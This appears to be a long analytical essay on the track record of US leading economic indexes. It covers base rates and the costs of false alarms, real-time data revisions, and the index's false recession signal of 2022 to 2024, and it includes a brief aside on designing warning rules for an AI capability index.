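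Filardo's probit model combines the spread between long-term and short-term interest rates, the spread between the yields of safer and riskier corporate bonds, share prices and the LEI. It estimates the probability of a recession a fixed number of months ahead, while Neftçi's model gives no date. But a fixed horizon is a handicap when lead times vary as much as they have in the past.

Some recent research handles the shortage of recessions by using cruder models. *Recession Forecasting Using Bayesian Classification* (Davig and Smalter Hall) uses naive Bayes, which treats the indicators as independent within each phase of the cycle. With unlimited data, naive Bayes would make more errors than logistic regression, a close relative of probit, but it needs less data to reach its best performance. It forecast recessions better than logistic regression up to 12 months ahead. *At-Risk Transformation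 for U.S. Recession Prediction* (Billakanti and Shin, 2026) replaces each indicator's value with a yes-or-no flag for unusual weakness, which consistently improved forecasts on new data. The diffusion index also discards the size of each movement, so this result gives some support for including it in the 3Ds rule.

### Base rates

How far users should trust a warning depends partly on how common the event is. Suppose that 120 out of 1,000 six-month periods precede an event, a base rate of 12%, and that a rule gives a warning in 85% of those 120 periods and a false alarm in 10% of the other 880. The rule gives 102 correct warnings and 88 false alarms, so the chance that a warning is correct is 102/190, or 54%.

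Now suppose that only 20 of the 1,000 periods precede an event, a base rate of 2%. The same rule gives 17 correct warnings and 98 false alarms, so the chance that a warning is correct is only 15%. In general,

P(event | warning) = db / [db + f(1 − b)]

where d is the detection rate, f is the false-alarm rate and b is the base rate. The higher figure is realistic for recessions, since Filardo's 2% chance a month amounts to about 11% over six months. A base rate of 2% corresponds to an event roughly every 25 years. For a warning of such an event to be right half the time, the rule would need a false-alarm rate of about 1.7%.

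Four of the 13 warnings from the three-month rule, or 31%, were false. This share differs from the false-alarm rate, which is the number of false alarms divided by the number of periods in which no recession followed, including the many with no warning.

When the rule gives no warning, the chance of an event falls from a base rate of 12% to about 2%, or from a base rate of 2% to 0.3%.

### The cost of each mistake

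A 15% chance may be enough to justify action. Suppose a manufacturer is deciding whether to postpone a new factory. Postponing it costs $1 million if no recession comes and saves $4 million, after all expenses, if one does. If p is the probability of a recession, the manufacturer should postpone when 4p is greater than 1 − p, which means when p is above 20%. The general formula is

p* = F / (F + M)

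where F is the cost of a false alarm and M is the cost of a miss, meaning the loss that a warning would have allowed someone to avoid. The manufacturer should act on a warning that is right 54% of the time and ignore one that is right 15% of the time. A company that would lose $9 million from a miss should act on both, because its threshold is 10%.

We can use the same costs to decide how strict the rule should be. The table compares the rule from the previous example with a stricter one.

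| | Strict rule | Loose rule |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 60% | 85% |
| False-alarm rate | 3% | 10% |
| Per 1,000 periods, base rate 12% | 48 misses, 26 false alarms | 18 misses, 88 false alarms |
| Per 1,000 periods, base rate 2% | 8 misses, 29 false alarms | 3 misses, 98 false alarms |

At a base rate of 12%, the loose rule avoids 30 misses but adds 62 false alarms, so it is better if a miss costs more than about twice as much as a false alarm. At 2%, it avoids only five misses and adds 69 false alarms, so a miss would have to cost about 14 times as much. The manufacturer, for whom a miss costs four times as much, should use the loose rule at 12% and the strict one at 2%.

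Filardo's probit model signals a recession at a probability of 50%, and he acknowledged that this threshold is best only if a false alarm and a missed recession are equally harmful. Central banks have reason to choose a lower one, because interest rate cuts take a long time to affect the economy and a missed recession leaves them little time to respond.

The harm from a false alarm can also depend on its timing. Davig and Smalter Hall penalize a false alarm in the middle of an expansion more heavily than one close to a turning point. This is reasonable because a company that turns cautious a few months early loses fewer sales than one that stays cautious through years of growth.

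The 3Ds threshold is a median, which describes past data and does not take costs like these into account. No single cut-off can suit both a central bank and a manufacturer, but publishing a probability alongside the signal would let each apply its own cut-off.

### How little nine recessions can establish

The detection and false-alarm rates in these examples are invented. Estimating the real ones is difficult with so few recessions.

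Suppose a rule has given nine warnings and a recession followed each one. If 28% of its warnings were false in the long run, the chance of nine correct warnings in a row would still be 0.72⁹, or about 5%. By the usual statistical standard, nine correct warnings are therefore too few to rule out a false share of nearly 30%. Ruling out a share above 5% would take 59 correct warnings in a row, which would take more than 400 years at the rate of recessions since 1960.

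Imperfect records are just as uncertain. Under the three-month rule, four of 13 warnings were false, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 9% to 61% for the long-run share of false warnings. Under the four-month version, two of seven were false, and the interval is 4% to 71%. We therefore cannot tell from these data which version is more reliable. Up to 2000, the 3Ds rule gave one false signal in seven (interval 0.4% to 58%), or three in nine if the borderline cases count (7% to 70%).

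Hundreds of months of data do not solve this problem, because the months in one episode are not independent. A false alarm that lasts two years is one mistake, even if it appears in the data as 24 wrong months. The confidence intervals are also too narrow if researchers chose the rule after seeing the recessions used to test it.

### An event with no history

An AI index might be meant to warn of something that has never happened, such as AI doing half of a laboratory's research in a month for the first time. With no past events, nobody can measure the detection rate or the share of warnings that come true. The index's makers can only run the warning rule on past data and count the false alarms. Even if the rule gave none in 20 quarters, its true false-alarm rate could be as high as 14% a quarter, or about one every two years.

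As a substitute, the makers could test whether their rule anticipated smaller events of the same kind, such as quarters in which task length grew unusually fast, or incidents with losses well below the level they ultimately care about. These tests would provide real detection and false-alarm rates for the smaller events. The rates would apply to the larger event only if similar developments lead up to it.

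An AI index's makers could also pool cases, as Kaminsky did with currency crises in 20 countries. They might treat programming, mathematics and translation as separate cases and record when models reached a professional standard in each. These cases, like several laboratories counted separately, would not be fully independent, because one new model can improve performance in all three fields at once.

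The makers can also test the rule on invented data. They might write out monthly figures for a scenario in which the doubling time of task length shrinks from six months to two, with realistic noise and publication delays, and check when the rule gives a warning. This test can identify a rule that would be useless in that scenario, but it can't show that a rule would work if events unfolded differently from how the makers imagined.

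None of these methods supplies the base rate. Forecasters can estimate it, but they will disagree, so the makers should publish results for the full range of estimates. If forecasters put the chance of the event in the next six months at between 1% and 10%, a warning from the rule with 85% detection and a 10% false alarm rate would raise that chance to between 8% and 49%.

Because the range is so wide, a staged response makes sense. The Conference Board's handbook describes a precedent from 1982, in which Zarnowitz and Moore compared the LEI's smoothed six-month growth with two bands, one around 3.3% a year and the other around zero. An AI regulator could similarly take inexpensive measures, such as extra testing, at a first level and halt deployment only at a second. If a miss would cost 50 times as much as the extra testing, the testing is worthwhile at any probability above 2%.

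## How well the indexes warned at the time

Barry Beckman helped produce the US government's indexes for more than two decades. In The Conference Board's handbook, he wrote that the latest version of the leading index appeared to have a good record, but that the versions that existed as each recession approached "rarely provided adequate signals". The Department of Commerce published the index through five recessions, and by his account users seldom got a timely and clear warning.

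Both statements can be true because the index's past values keep being revised. A chart of the LEI published today shows what its present components, data and factors would have indicated in 1973 or 1990. To learn what people could see in those years, researchers need real-time data, the figures as first published.

### How the record changes afterward

Statistical agencies revise their figures when late survey returns arrive. The index's makers replace components, usually after seeing how the new ones behaved in recent recessions. They also recalculate the standardization factors and apply them to earlier decades, as The Conference Board did with jobless claims after the pandemic.

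Koenig and Emery (1993), two economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, reported in *Why the Composite Index of Leading Indicators Doesn't Lead* that data revisions are frequent but usually have little effect on the index. Changes in method had sometimes altered it substantially, and they listed seven years between 1969 and 1989 with important changes in method.

One example is the recession that began after the peak of November 1973. In the version of the index available that month, the only signs of trouble were one-month pauses in growth in April and September. In the version available in April 1992, the index had peaked in March 1973, eight months before the economy, but a manager in 1973 did not have those figures to act on.

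The index's lead time for the 1990 recession depends on which set of components is used. It turned down 18 months before the economy peaked with the components chosen in 1989, and six months before with those chosen in 1996. The Conference Board presented the shorter lead as an improvement, and a warning six months ahead is probably more useful than one 18 months ahead, but the 1996 revision came six years after the recession.

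To measure how much such changes affect a fixed rule, Filardo applied the three-month rule to each of the 256 versions of the index published from January 1977 to April 1998. Depending on the version, the rule signaled the 1990 recession anywhere from 12 months before it started to three months after, and the 1973 to 1975 recession anywhere from eight months before to four months after. Revisions also tended to remove false signals. His probit model was much less affected by revisions, largely because it relied on interest rates and share prices, which are not revised.

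Joseph Carson, a former Commerce Department economist, noted in Haver Analytics' *Composite Index Of Leading Indicators* (2023) that 40% of the series in the index in the 1980s and 1990s were no longer in it. He argued that if the index fails, its makers will redesign it until it fits, which does not help people who had to make decisions earlier. Many series were replaced for other reasons, but the new version's record before its introduction is still partly a product of hindsight.

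### Forecasting growth with first-published figures

Diebold and Rudebusch (1991), in *Forecasting Output with the Composite Leading Index*, tried to test the index without hindsight. Earlier researchers had often fitted an equation to the first part of the revised data and tested it on the rest. This method fits the equation without data from later months, but the data for the earlier months may still include corrections that nobody had at the time.

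Diebold and Rudebusch tested the index using every version of it from 1968 to 1988. For each month, they refitted their equation and made a forecast using only the figures available by then. The index improved forecasts of industrial production when they used the revised history, but not when they used the figures as published at the time. They suspected that the index's makers had chosen components because they fit past data.

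McGuckin and Ozyildirim of the Conference Board tested this explanation in *Real-Time Tests of the Leading Economic Index* (2003). They extended the collection to 407 versions, ending in October 2002, and predicted growth in the CEI instead of industrial production, over spans of one to nine months. Their 36 equations differed in the span, the number of past values and how far ahead they forecast. The table shows how much the LEI changed the average squared error, compared with forecasts from the CEI's own past.

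| Forecast period | With the revised LEI | With the LEI as first published | Equations that the first-published LEI did not improve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1968–2002 | −34% | −8% | 3 of 36 |
| 1968–1988 | −37% | −8% | 7 of 36 |
| 1989–2002 | −20% | −10% | 2 of 36 |

About three-quarters of the apparent benefit therefore disappears when forecasters have only the original figures. An 8% reduction in the squared error is only about a 4% reduction in the typical error. However, the test was harder on the LEI than real forecasting would have been, because the competing forecasts used the CEI's revised past, which was more accurate than anything forecasters had at the time.

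McGuckin and Ozyildirim rebuilt the index from first-published data, keeping the list of components fixed, to isolate the effect of replacing them. From 1989 to 2002, the 1996 list reduced the squared error by 12%, while the 1989 list increased it by 2%. They concluded that new components had not caused the index's poor performance in earlier studies, and that the 1996 list was a real improvement.

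Their results for 1989 to 1996 cast some doubt on the second conclusion. In those years the two lists reduced the error by similar amounts, 16% and 17%, so the old list must have done badly after 1996. The averages also imply that nearly all of the new list's gain came before 1996, in years its makers had already seen, and that it made little difference afterwards. Replacing the old list was still worthwhile, because keeping it would have made the forecasts worse, but there was not yet evidence that the new one could predict growth in years its makers had not seen.

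The results also depend heavily on the choice of equation. An earlier test in The Conference Board's handbook, on first-published data from 1989 to January 2000, used simpler equations with the same target. Adding the LEI increased the average error from 2.64 to 2.89. The researchers gave this result little weight because the sample was small and included only one recession. McGuckin and Ozyildirim used more flexible equations and found a gain in accuracy over nearly the same years. They also reproduced Diebold and Rudebusch's negative result on the longer sample when they used the original type of equation.

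Heij, van Dijk and Groenen (2009), at Erasmus University Rotterdam, then reached almost the opposite conclusion about the two targets. They found that the LEI helped to predict the growth of industrial production in real time, but that more elaborate models did not forecast the CEI significantly more accurately than models using only its own past values. James Hamilton and Gabriel Perez-Quiros had also reported in 1996, using a different method, that the LEI helped to forecast the country's total output in real time.

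The favorable studies outnumber the unfavorable ones, so the index probably contains some information about growth in the coming months that current data lack. The gain in forecast accuracy is small, and a forecaster could easily lose it by choosing the wrong equation. The results are also averages over all months, most of them in expansions, while users mainly want to know about the few months before a recession.

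### Recognizing a recession in time

Koenig and Emery applied a version of Neftçi's formula to each release of the index since November 1968, when Commerce first published it. The estimated probability of a recession had reached 90% by the start of only one recession out of five. A threshold of 70% would have added a warning of the 1981 recession, but also a series of false warnings in 1984. At the 90% threshold, the index also gave advance notice of only one recovery in five.

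They then measured how late the warnings were. In the table, a warning stays in force until a recession begins or the index reaches a new high.

| Threshold | Average delay after the recession began | Months with false warnings |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3.2 months | 0 |
| 70% | 1.6 months | 8 |

Revised data would also have led forecasters to choose the worse rule for ending a warning. Withdrawing the warning as soon as the probability dropped below the threshold seemed better on the revised history, but keeping it until the index reached a new high was better on the original figures.

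Revisions are only part of the reason for the delays. Koenig and Emery divided each decline in the revised leading index from 1948 to 1991 into three equal parts. The index fell by an average of 0.38% a month in the first part and 0.91% in the last, while the coincident index fell by 0.81% a month from the beginning. The leading index therefore falls slowly at first, when users most need a clear signal. Forecasters recognized a peak about a month sooner for each extra percentage point that the leading index fell in the six months after the peak.

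None of Moore and Shiskin's six tests measures how sharply a series turns. Koenig and Emery recommended giving sharpness as much weight as timing. They had only nine peaks to work with, but their reasoning is sound, because a long lead is of little use if most of it passes before anyone can tell the decline from noise.

More elaborate statistics may not help much either. Emery and Koenig also found, in *Misleading indicators?* (1991), that simple rules of thumb had often done as well as sophisticated methods, and that neither gave reliable advance warning.

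A warning that comes three months after a recession begins can still be useful. The NBER's committee announced the July 1990 peak only in April 1991, nine months later. A company that learned of the recession in October 1990 could have cut its orders for the winter. Koenig and Emery accepted that the index might give earlier information than other sources.

### Stock and Watson's index in 1990

The 1990 recession was also the first test of Stock and Watson's leading index, which they had developed in the 1980s. They had compared hundreds of possible versions, perhaps thousands, before settling on one with seven leading series. Four came from financial markets: the ten-year Treasury yield, the spread between long-term and short-term interest rates, a spread that measured credit risk, and the exchange rate. The others were building permits, unfilled orders for durable goods, and the number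 of people working part-time because business was slack.

The model used these series to estimate the probability that the economy would be in recession six months later. Filardo found that, on past data, it had typically signaled recessions four to five months ahead, with only one minor false signal.

The economy peaked in July 1990. On November 1, the NBER, which published the index, was still reporting that the "chances of a recession in 1990 remain low", as Koenig and Emery recount. The six-month recession probability did not jump until four months into the recession, and even then it stayed below the 50% threshold. Later in November, the model put the likelihood that the economy was already in recession at 80%, but by then many people could see that it was.

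Stock and Watson analyzed the failure in detail and found that the interest rate spreads and the exchange rate had given optimistic signals. Tight monetary policy had accompanied earlier recessions, and it tends to raise short-term interest rates above long-term ones. Policy in 1990 was not particularly tight, so the spreads did not signal a recession. In response, Stock and Watson developed an alternative index.

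Their explanation is convincing but may be incomplete. Filardo's probit model, which also relied on financial series, missed the same recession at every horizon from four to 12 months. Financial data give little warning of a recession whose cause does not show up in them. But after such a wide search, some of the seven series may also have fitted past recessions by chance.

A simpler long-leading index, which researchers at Columbia University designed to turn earlier than the government's, did slightly better. Its release of June 5, 1990, showed a third consecutive decline. The warning came one month before the peak, ahead of the recession, though Koenig and Emery were unimpressed by so short a lead.

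### The recessions since 2000

The table compares the last three recessions with the dates on which the NBER's committee announced their peaks.

| Peak | Announcement of the peak | Trough |
|---|---|---|
| March 2001 | November 2001 | November 2001 |
| December 2007 | December 2008 | June 2009 |
| February 2020 | June 2020 | April 2020 |

In two of the three cases, the recession was over or ending by the time the committee announced that it had begun. An index can therefore signal a recession late and still do so well before the official announcement.

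The LEI performed well in the 2001 recession. McGuckin and Ozyildirim cite Filardo's later study of that recession, which found that common rules based on the index worked with the data available at the time. This is stronger evidence than a good fit to earlier recessions, because Filardo had described and tested several of the rules in 1999.

The LEI fell in October, November and December 2007, and The Conference Board published the third decline in January 2008. Users of the three-month rule therefore got their signal about a month after the economy peaked and the recession began, but more than ten months before the committee announced the peak. The 2012 version of the index shows a 21-month lead before the same peak, but that version was not available in 2007.

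The 2020 recession shows how hard it can be to judge whether a warning was correct. The Conference Board reported in November 2019 that the LEI had fallen for three months in a row, and the economy peaked in February 2020. A researcher who compares only the dates would count this as a correct warning about three months ahead. But the recession came from a pandemic that neither investors nor purchasing managers could have foreseen in the autumn of 2019. The index had recovered somewhat by January, and the first estimate for February, published in March, was a rise of 0.1%. The March figure was a fall of 6.7%, the largest on record at that time.

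It would be unreasonable to blame the LEI for failing to predict the pandemic, or to praise it for weakening in 2019. But because there were only three recessions in two decades, its record changes considerably depending on whether the 2020 recession is counted.

### The mistaken call of 2011

Geoffrey Moore founded the Economic Cycle Research Institute (ECRI) in New York in the 1990s to continue his work on indicators. The institute had correctly warned of a recession in March 2001, and journalists followed its forecasts closely. On September 30, 2011, it announced that the United States was heading into a new recession and that policymakers could do nothing to prevent it.

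In July 2012 Lakshman Achuthan, one of the institute's founders, said that a recession had already started. He argued that early data often fail to show the beginning of a recession and that later revisions would reveal this one. He was right about early data, but the revised data did not show a recession in 2012 either, and the expansion continued until February 2020.

The institute based its forecast on many specialized leading indexes that were weakening together, rather than on one erratic series. Agreement among indexes should make a warning more reliable, but less so when they respond to the same events. In the summer of 2011, Europe's debt crisis and a dispute over the US government's borrowing limit had shaken financial markets and confidence.

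ECRI's call was public, dated and unambiguous, so everyone could see that it was wrong. But outsiders had more trouble learning from the error because ECRI kept much of its method private. They could not check which rule had given the signal or how that rule would have performed on older data.

### Keeping the index current

Until 2001, the LEI for a given month was calculated only once data for all its components were available. For example, the figure published on August 30, 2000, was for July, even though share prices and interest rates for August were already available. Since 2001, The Conference Board has estimated the missing components by autoregression, which predicts a series from its own recent values.

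The Conference Board's researchers tested the old and new methods on data from 1970 to 2000, comparing each with the complete index for the current month, which nobody could have calculated until later. The old method used the previous month's index and had a typical error of 1.01 points. The new method predicted each missing series from its last two values and reduced the typical error to 0.59 points. It gives users a more current figure, but part of that figure is a forecast.

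That is a reasonable trade-off when one or two series are a month late, but it was less satisfactory during the US government shutdown from October 1 to November 12, 2025. The Department of Labor and the Census Bureau supply half of the LEI's components: factory hours, jobless claims, building permits and two of the three measures of orders. The shutdown delayed much of their work, and some data for October never appeared. Autoregression continues a series' recent pattern, so the estimates would not have shown a sudden collapse in orders or permits that month.

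The release schedule seems to have taken until spring to recover. The Conference Board's *Leading Economic Index® (LEI) for the US Declined in March* (2026), dated April 30, gave the changes for February and March together. The February figure therefore came out about two months after the month ended, compared with less than three weeks for the May figure.

In 2026 The Conference Board made its yearly benchmark revision with the June release, and the level of the index rose abruptly.

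| | LEI | CEI |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026, before the revision | 97.3 | 115.2 |
| March 2026, implied by the revised figures | about 99.0 | about 114.3 |
| May 2026, after the revision | 99.3 | 114.6 |

The Conference Board's *Leading Economic Index® (LEI) for the US Rose* (2026) reported increases of 0.2% in April and 0.1% in May. Dividing the May level of 99.3 by 1.002 and 1.001 gives a revised March figure of 99.0. The LEI therefore rose by only about 0.3 points between March and May, and the revision added the other 1.7.

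Someone who compared the two releases without reading the notes would have seen an increase of 2.1% in two months, an annual rate of about 13%. The Conference Board stated that the revision did not change the index's cyclical properties, meaning its pattern of rises and falls. That may be true of the turning points, but anyone using a particular level of the index as a warning threshold would have had to reset it.

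### Preserving the evidence

According to a caption in the April 2026 release, the 3Ds rule signaled a recession in September 2025. But the figures in the same release fall just short of the rule's threshold. They show the LEI falling 2.1% over the six months to September, or 4.2% at an annual rate, and the threshold is −4.3%. The signal may have been correct under the mid-2025 threshold of −4.1%, or later revisions may have made the fall smaller. A researcher would need the original release to find out.

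The first safeguard is therefore an archive of every release, including the components, the factors and a note of which values were estimates. McGuckin and Ozyildirim could rebuild the index with different lists of components only from 1989 onward, because the Commerce Department did not store the component data electronically before then. For earlier years they had the published index but could not separate the effects of its components. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis now keeps a public archive of past versions of many economic series. An AI index would need a similar archive of its test scores, with the model version and test settings recorded for each score.

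The warning rule also needs a dated record. If the publisher changes a threshold, it should keep the old one on file and judge each signal by the rule in force when the signal was issued. A public list of signals, each with its publication date and a deadline for the predicted event, would prevent both ECRI and its critics from changing the terms later. The list should include signals the publisher chose to disregard, such as the 3Ds signal of August 2025.

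Tests of an index should use the figures that were available on each date. Researchers must also decide in advance whether to score the forecasts against the first estimate of the target or a later, more accurate one. After replacing components, the publisher could keep calculating the old version for several years so the two can be compared. McGuckin and Ozyildirim had to reconstruct this comparison for the 1996 change. Without that work, nobody would have known how badly the old list performed afterward.

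The record of a new version of an index should start on the day it comes into use. By that standard, the current list of ten components, adopted in 2012, has been through only one recession, which was caused by a pandemic.

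## The false alarm of 2022 to 2024

The LEI also had its present ten components during its steepest and longest decline that was not followed by a recession. The index reached a record high in December 2021, dipped in January 2022, rebounded in February, and then fell almost continuously until early 2024. Haver Analytics' *U.S. Leading Economic Index Drops in September, Down for 18 Straight Months* gives the record as 117.8 and the September 2023 level as 104.6, a fall of 11.2%.

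### The moving forecast

In July 2022, after four monthly declines in the LEI, The Conference Board (2022) announced that a recession was likely around the end of 2022 and early 2023. The announcement came slightly before the index met the threshold in the organization's own 3Ds rule. A month later, the business news site CFO Dive reported that the LEI had fallen by 1.6% from January to July. That is an annual rate of 3.2%, less than the 4.0% decline the rule then required.

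The August figures crossed the threshold, with the LEI down 2.7% in six months, or 5.3% at an annual rate. The Conference Board (2022) reported in September that only jobless claims and the interest rate spread had contributed positively over that time. On December 7, Ozyildirim (2022) repeated the forecast in *Leading Economic Indicators and the Oncoming Recession* that a recession would begin around the end of 2022 or early in 2023.

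The recession did not begin, and its predicted start kept moving later. In January 2023 The Conference Board expected economic activity to shrink in the coming quarters and recover in the last quarter of the year. In July the property news site GlobeSt quoted a forecast of a recession from the third quarter of 2023 to the first quarter of 2024. A month later, according to Reuters, the start had moved to the fourth quarter. By October the forecast was for the first half of 2024, and Albany CEO's *The Conference Board Leading Economic Index for the U.S. Fell Again* (2023) shows the same forecast in December. The last version, in Athens CEO's *The Conference Board Leading Economic Index (LEI) for the U.S. Inched Down* (2024), had GDP shrinking in the second and third quarters of 2024. In the 18 months from July 2022 to January 2024, the expected start of the recession moved about 15 months later.

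A user who wanted a deadline could have used the longest lead in the index's history, the 21 months by which its 2012 version led the December 2007 peak. The LEI's decline passed 21 months in September 2023.

The Conference Board withdrew its recession forecast in February 2024. Yardeni (2024), in *Leading Indicator Still Misleading*, quotes the Board's explanation that six of the ten components had contributed positively over the six months to January, so the index no longer signaled a recession. The Board now expected almost no growth in the second and third quarters of 2024, but growth was about 3% in both.

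Yardeni counted January 2024 as the 23rd monthly decline in a row, one short of the record set from 2007 to 2009. Reuters' count implies 22. The two counts differ on March 2022, which The Conference Board first reported as a 0.3% rise and later revised to a 0.1% fall.

The index kept falling after the withdrawal. Georgia CEO's *The Conference Board Leading Economic Index for the US Declined in September* (2024) reports a decline of 2.6% over the six months to September 2024, compared with 2.2% over the previous six. The 2.6% decline is 5.1% at an annual rate, deeper than the 4.4% threshold of January 2024. No recession followed this decline either.

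### What the economy did

The CEI rose throughout.

| Six months to | LEI | CEI |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | −2.3% | +0.4% |
| December 2022 | −3.8% | +1.1% |
| August 2023 | −3.8% | +0.8% |

The first two rows come from The Conference Board (2023), a release of February 1, 2023, that replaced figures published nine days earlier. In the earlier version, the LEI fell by 4.2% in the second half of 2022 and the CEI rose by 1.4%. The LEI declined at an annual rate of more than 7% in both versions, so the false signal was not a borderline case that better data would have prevented.

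The CEI rose by another 1.1% over the second half of 2023. GDP grew by close to 3% in 2023 and again in 2024. Employers added more than two million jobs in 2023, and the unemployment rate stayed below 4% from February 2022 to April 2024.

Moore's old defense, that the index also predicts slowdowns, holds for part of the episode. GDP grew about 6% in 2021 as the economy reopened, and less than half as fast in 2022. A user who cared about slowdowns could fairly count the LEI's first months of decline as a correct signal. But growth picked up in 2023 while the LEI was still falling steeply. That September, The Conference Board's *LEI for the U.S. Fell Again in August* (2023) forecast growth of 0.8% for 2024, less than a third of the actual rate.

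### Which components fell

In 2022 the weakness was broad. The Conference Board's July release listed pessimistic consumers, falling share prices, weaker factory orders and a softer labor market. In August The Conference Board (2022) reported that the diffusion index had been below 50 for four months.

In 2023 fewer components drove the decline. Albany CEO's *The Conference Board Leading Economic Index for the U.S. Declined Again* (2023) reports that share prices and the labor market were already adding to the index in January, but orders, consumer expectations and credit conditions outweighed them. The interest rate spread had also just turned negative. By August the decline was attributed to weak new orders, worsening consumer expectations, high interest rates and tight credit.

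These causes correspond closely to the components that enter the index by level: ISM new orders, the spread, the Leading Credit Index and, probably, consumer expectations. Such components keep lowering the index for as long as they stay below their neutral levels.

### How much the yield spread subtracted

The spread is the easiest of the four to calculate because its neutral level is zero and the data are public. The table multiplies the quarterly averages from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's *10-Year Treasury Constant Maturity Minus Federal Funds Rate* by the 2022 factor of 0.1247, then by three for the months in each quarter.

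| Quarter | Average spread, percentage points | Effect on the LEI |
|---|---|---|
| Third, 2022 | +0.90 | +0.34% |
| Fourth, 2022 | +0.18 | +0.07% |
| First, 2023 | −0.88 | −0.33% |
| Second, 2023 | −1.39 | −0.52% |
| Third, 2023 | −1.11 | −0.42% |

The inverted spread took almost 1.3% off the LEI in the first three quarters of 2023. The index fell by about 5.5% over those nine months, from 110.7 to 104.6, so the spread directly accounts for a little less than a quarter of the decline. If the spread had stayed at plus one percentage point, the index would have ended the period about 2.4% higher.

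Other components started the decline, and the spread later prolonged it. The spread cannot explain the first year of the fall. The Federal Reserve had barely begun to raise interest rates in early 2022, and the spread averaged about two points in the first half of that year, which added roughly 1.5% to the LEI. Its total contribution from the peak of December 2021 to September 2023 was slightly positive.

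The negative interest rate spread was shrinking by the autumn. The component charts in Yardeni Research's *Economic Indicators* (2023) show it at −0.95 percentage points in September and −0.53 in October, when it was still taking about 0.07% off the index.

The 3Ds rule would most likely still have signaled a recession without the spread. The LEI fell by 3.8% in the six months to August 2023, and the spread accounts for about 0.9 points of that. The remaining 2.9% is 5.7% at an annual rate, above the 4.2% threshold. Dropping the spread would also change the other factors and the trend adjustment, which would probably make the fall somewhat smaller.

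### The other level-based components

The effect of the surveys is harder to establish and can only be estimated roughly. If ISM new orders stayed one standard deviation below average for the nine months to September 2023, they would have subtracted about 1.5% from the index, using the 2022 factor of 0.1702. If consumer expectations were equally weak and had about the same factor, the two together would have subtracted about 3%.

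| Source of the decline, December 2022 to September 2023 | Effect on the LEI |
|---|---|
| Interest rate spread | −1.3% |
| Trend adjustment, at about −0.08% a month | −0.7% |
| ISM new orders (assumed) | −1.5% |
| Consumer expectations (assumed) | −1.5% |
| The other seven components together | −0.5% |
| Total | −5.5% |

On these assumptions, three components and a constant accounted for nine-tenths of the decline. Without the three components, the index would have fallen about 0.9% over the six months to August, or 1.8% at an annual rate, and the rule would have given no signal.

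The end of the episode fits this explanation well. In December 2023 six of the ten components contributed positively, and the LEI still fell.

However, an occasional long false alarm may be acceptable if using levels gives earlier warnings of real recessions. The LEI has used levels for the ISM survey and the credit index only since 2012, which is too short a time to tell whether using levels does this.

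### Goods and services

The investment research firm Ned Davis Research blamed the choice of components. Business Insider's *One of the most commonly cited recession indicators that's been flashing red* (2024) reports that the firm classed five of the ten as measures of goods and three as financial. Only jobless claims covered services, which the firm estimated make up about 85% of the economy. Yardeni agreed and wrote that the LEI was "due for a product recall".

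The imbalance already existed in 2001 and 2007, when the American economy also consisted mostly of services, yet the LEI fell before both recessions. Ned Davis Research therefore added the pandemic to its argument. Households that could not travel or eat out in 2020 and 2021 bought furniture, electronics and exercise equipment. When they went back to restaurants and airports, goods orders weakened although total spending was still growing. An index made largely of goods series would fall during this shift even without a downturn.

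That is a better explanation, but it implies that the goods sector itself should have been in recession, and the evidence for this is mixed. Industrial production fell for three months in a row at the end of 2022, but it was roughly flat over 2023 as a whole, and in August it was one of the two strongest contributors to the CEI. The shift to services can explain why the economy did better than its factories, but not why the LEI fell about as fast as it does before a serious recession while factories only stagnated.

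### Surveys that were gloomier than spending

In *Why the index of leading indicators failed*, written in the autumn of 2023, the pseudonymous blogger New Deal democrat gives one reason for that gap. The ISM survey counts companies without weighting them by size or by how much their business has changed. Suppose orders fall by 2% at each of 60 of 100 equally large manufacturers and rise by 10% at each of the other 40. The survey's index would be 40, a very poor reading, but total orders would have risen by 2.8%.

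Something like this seems to have happened. Carmakers had been short of parts since the pandemic. As supplies recovered, they increased production and sales strongly, while a larger number of other industries shrank slightly. The ISM index dropped to levels that had usually meant a recession and stayed there through most of 2023.

Building permits misled forecasters in a related way. Permits fell, but shortages of lumber and other materials had left builders with a backlog that kept crews busy. The number of homes under construction normally turns down three to six months after permits do. This time it peaked a year after permits did, and New Deal democrat found it only 2% below that peak in autumn 2023.

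In surveys, consumers were also pessimistic about business conditions because inflation was high, but most had jobs and kept spending. The LEI includes their expectations but, apart from orders for consumer goods, very little data on their purchases.

### Falling prices, savings and public spending

The components may also have been right about the economy's direction in 2022, and something may then have pushed it the other way. New Deal democrat credits cheaper energy and materials. After June 2022, gasoline prices fell by about 40% and commodity prices overall by about 10%. In the previous hundred years, commodities had fallen faster only in the Great Depression, the slump of 1938 and the recession of 2007 to 2009, each time because demand collapsed. In 2022 the main causes were recovering supply chains and perhaps a weaker Chinese economy, so American households and companies had more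 money left for other things.

An older version of the LEI would have been even less accurate. Until 1996 the index counted rising materials prices as a sign of growth ahead, so this windfall from cheaper materials would have lowered it.

Households had also saved roughly $2 trillion more than usual during the pandemic, partly from government payments, and they could draw on those savings when prices rose. Public spending also supported the economy. Government purchases grew in 2023 and the federal deficit widened, although in July of that year The Conference Board had listed reduced government spending among its reasons for expecting a recession. None of the ten components measures savings or public spending.

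All of this supported growth, but it is less clear whether it prevented a recession. New Deal democrat thought in autumn 2023 that the boost from falling prices had almost certainly ended. If that boost had been the economy's main support, growth should have weakened in 2024, but it barely changed.

### A risk that did not materialize

The LEI's defenders can say that it measured a real risk. The Federal Reserve raised interest rates from almost zero to more than 5% in about 16 months, and earlier increases of that size had often been followed by recession. If the chance of a recession within a year was 60%, a good index should have given a warning, even though there was a 40% chance that no recession would come.

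A single false signal cannot refute a stated probability of recession, but a series of them can. The 3Ds rule gave its second false signal in 2025. If each signal meant a 70% chance of recession, two independent signals would both be false only 9% of the time. At 54%, this would happen 21% of the time.

The defense would also be easier to judge if The Conference Board had published a probability. Jan Hatzius, Goldman Sachs's chief economist, lowered his estimate of the probability of a recession from 25% to 20% in July 2023. Readers can score that number against the outcome, which they can't do with the word "likely". The Conference Board had also forecast a recession outright and given dates for it, which is a stronger claim than saying the risk was high.

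### Recalculating the index

Researchers with access to the components could separate most of these explanations by changing one feature of the index at a time.

| Explanation | Change to make | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Too few services | Add new orders at service companies, which the ISM has surveyed since 1997 | The index holds steady in 2023 and still falls before the recession of 2007 |
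| Level-based components | Enter all four by their changes | The decline ends by early 2023, and earlier warnings survive |
| Gloomy surveys | Replace both surveys with figures for actual orders and spending | The decline is much smaller, even if the new series enter by level |
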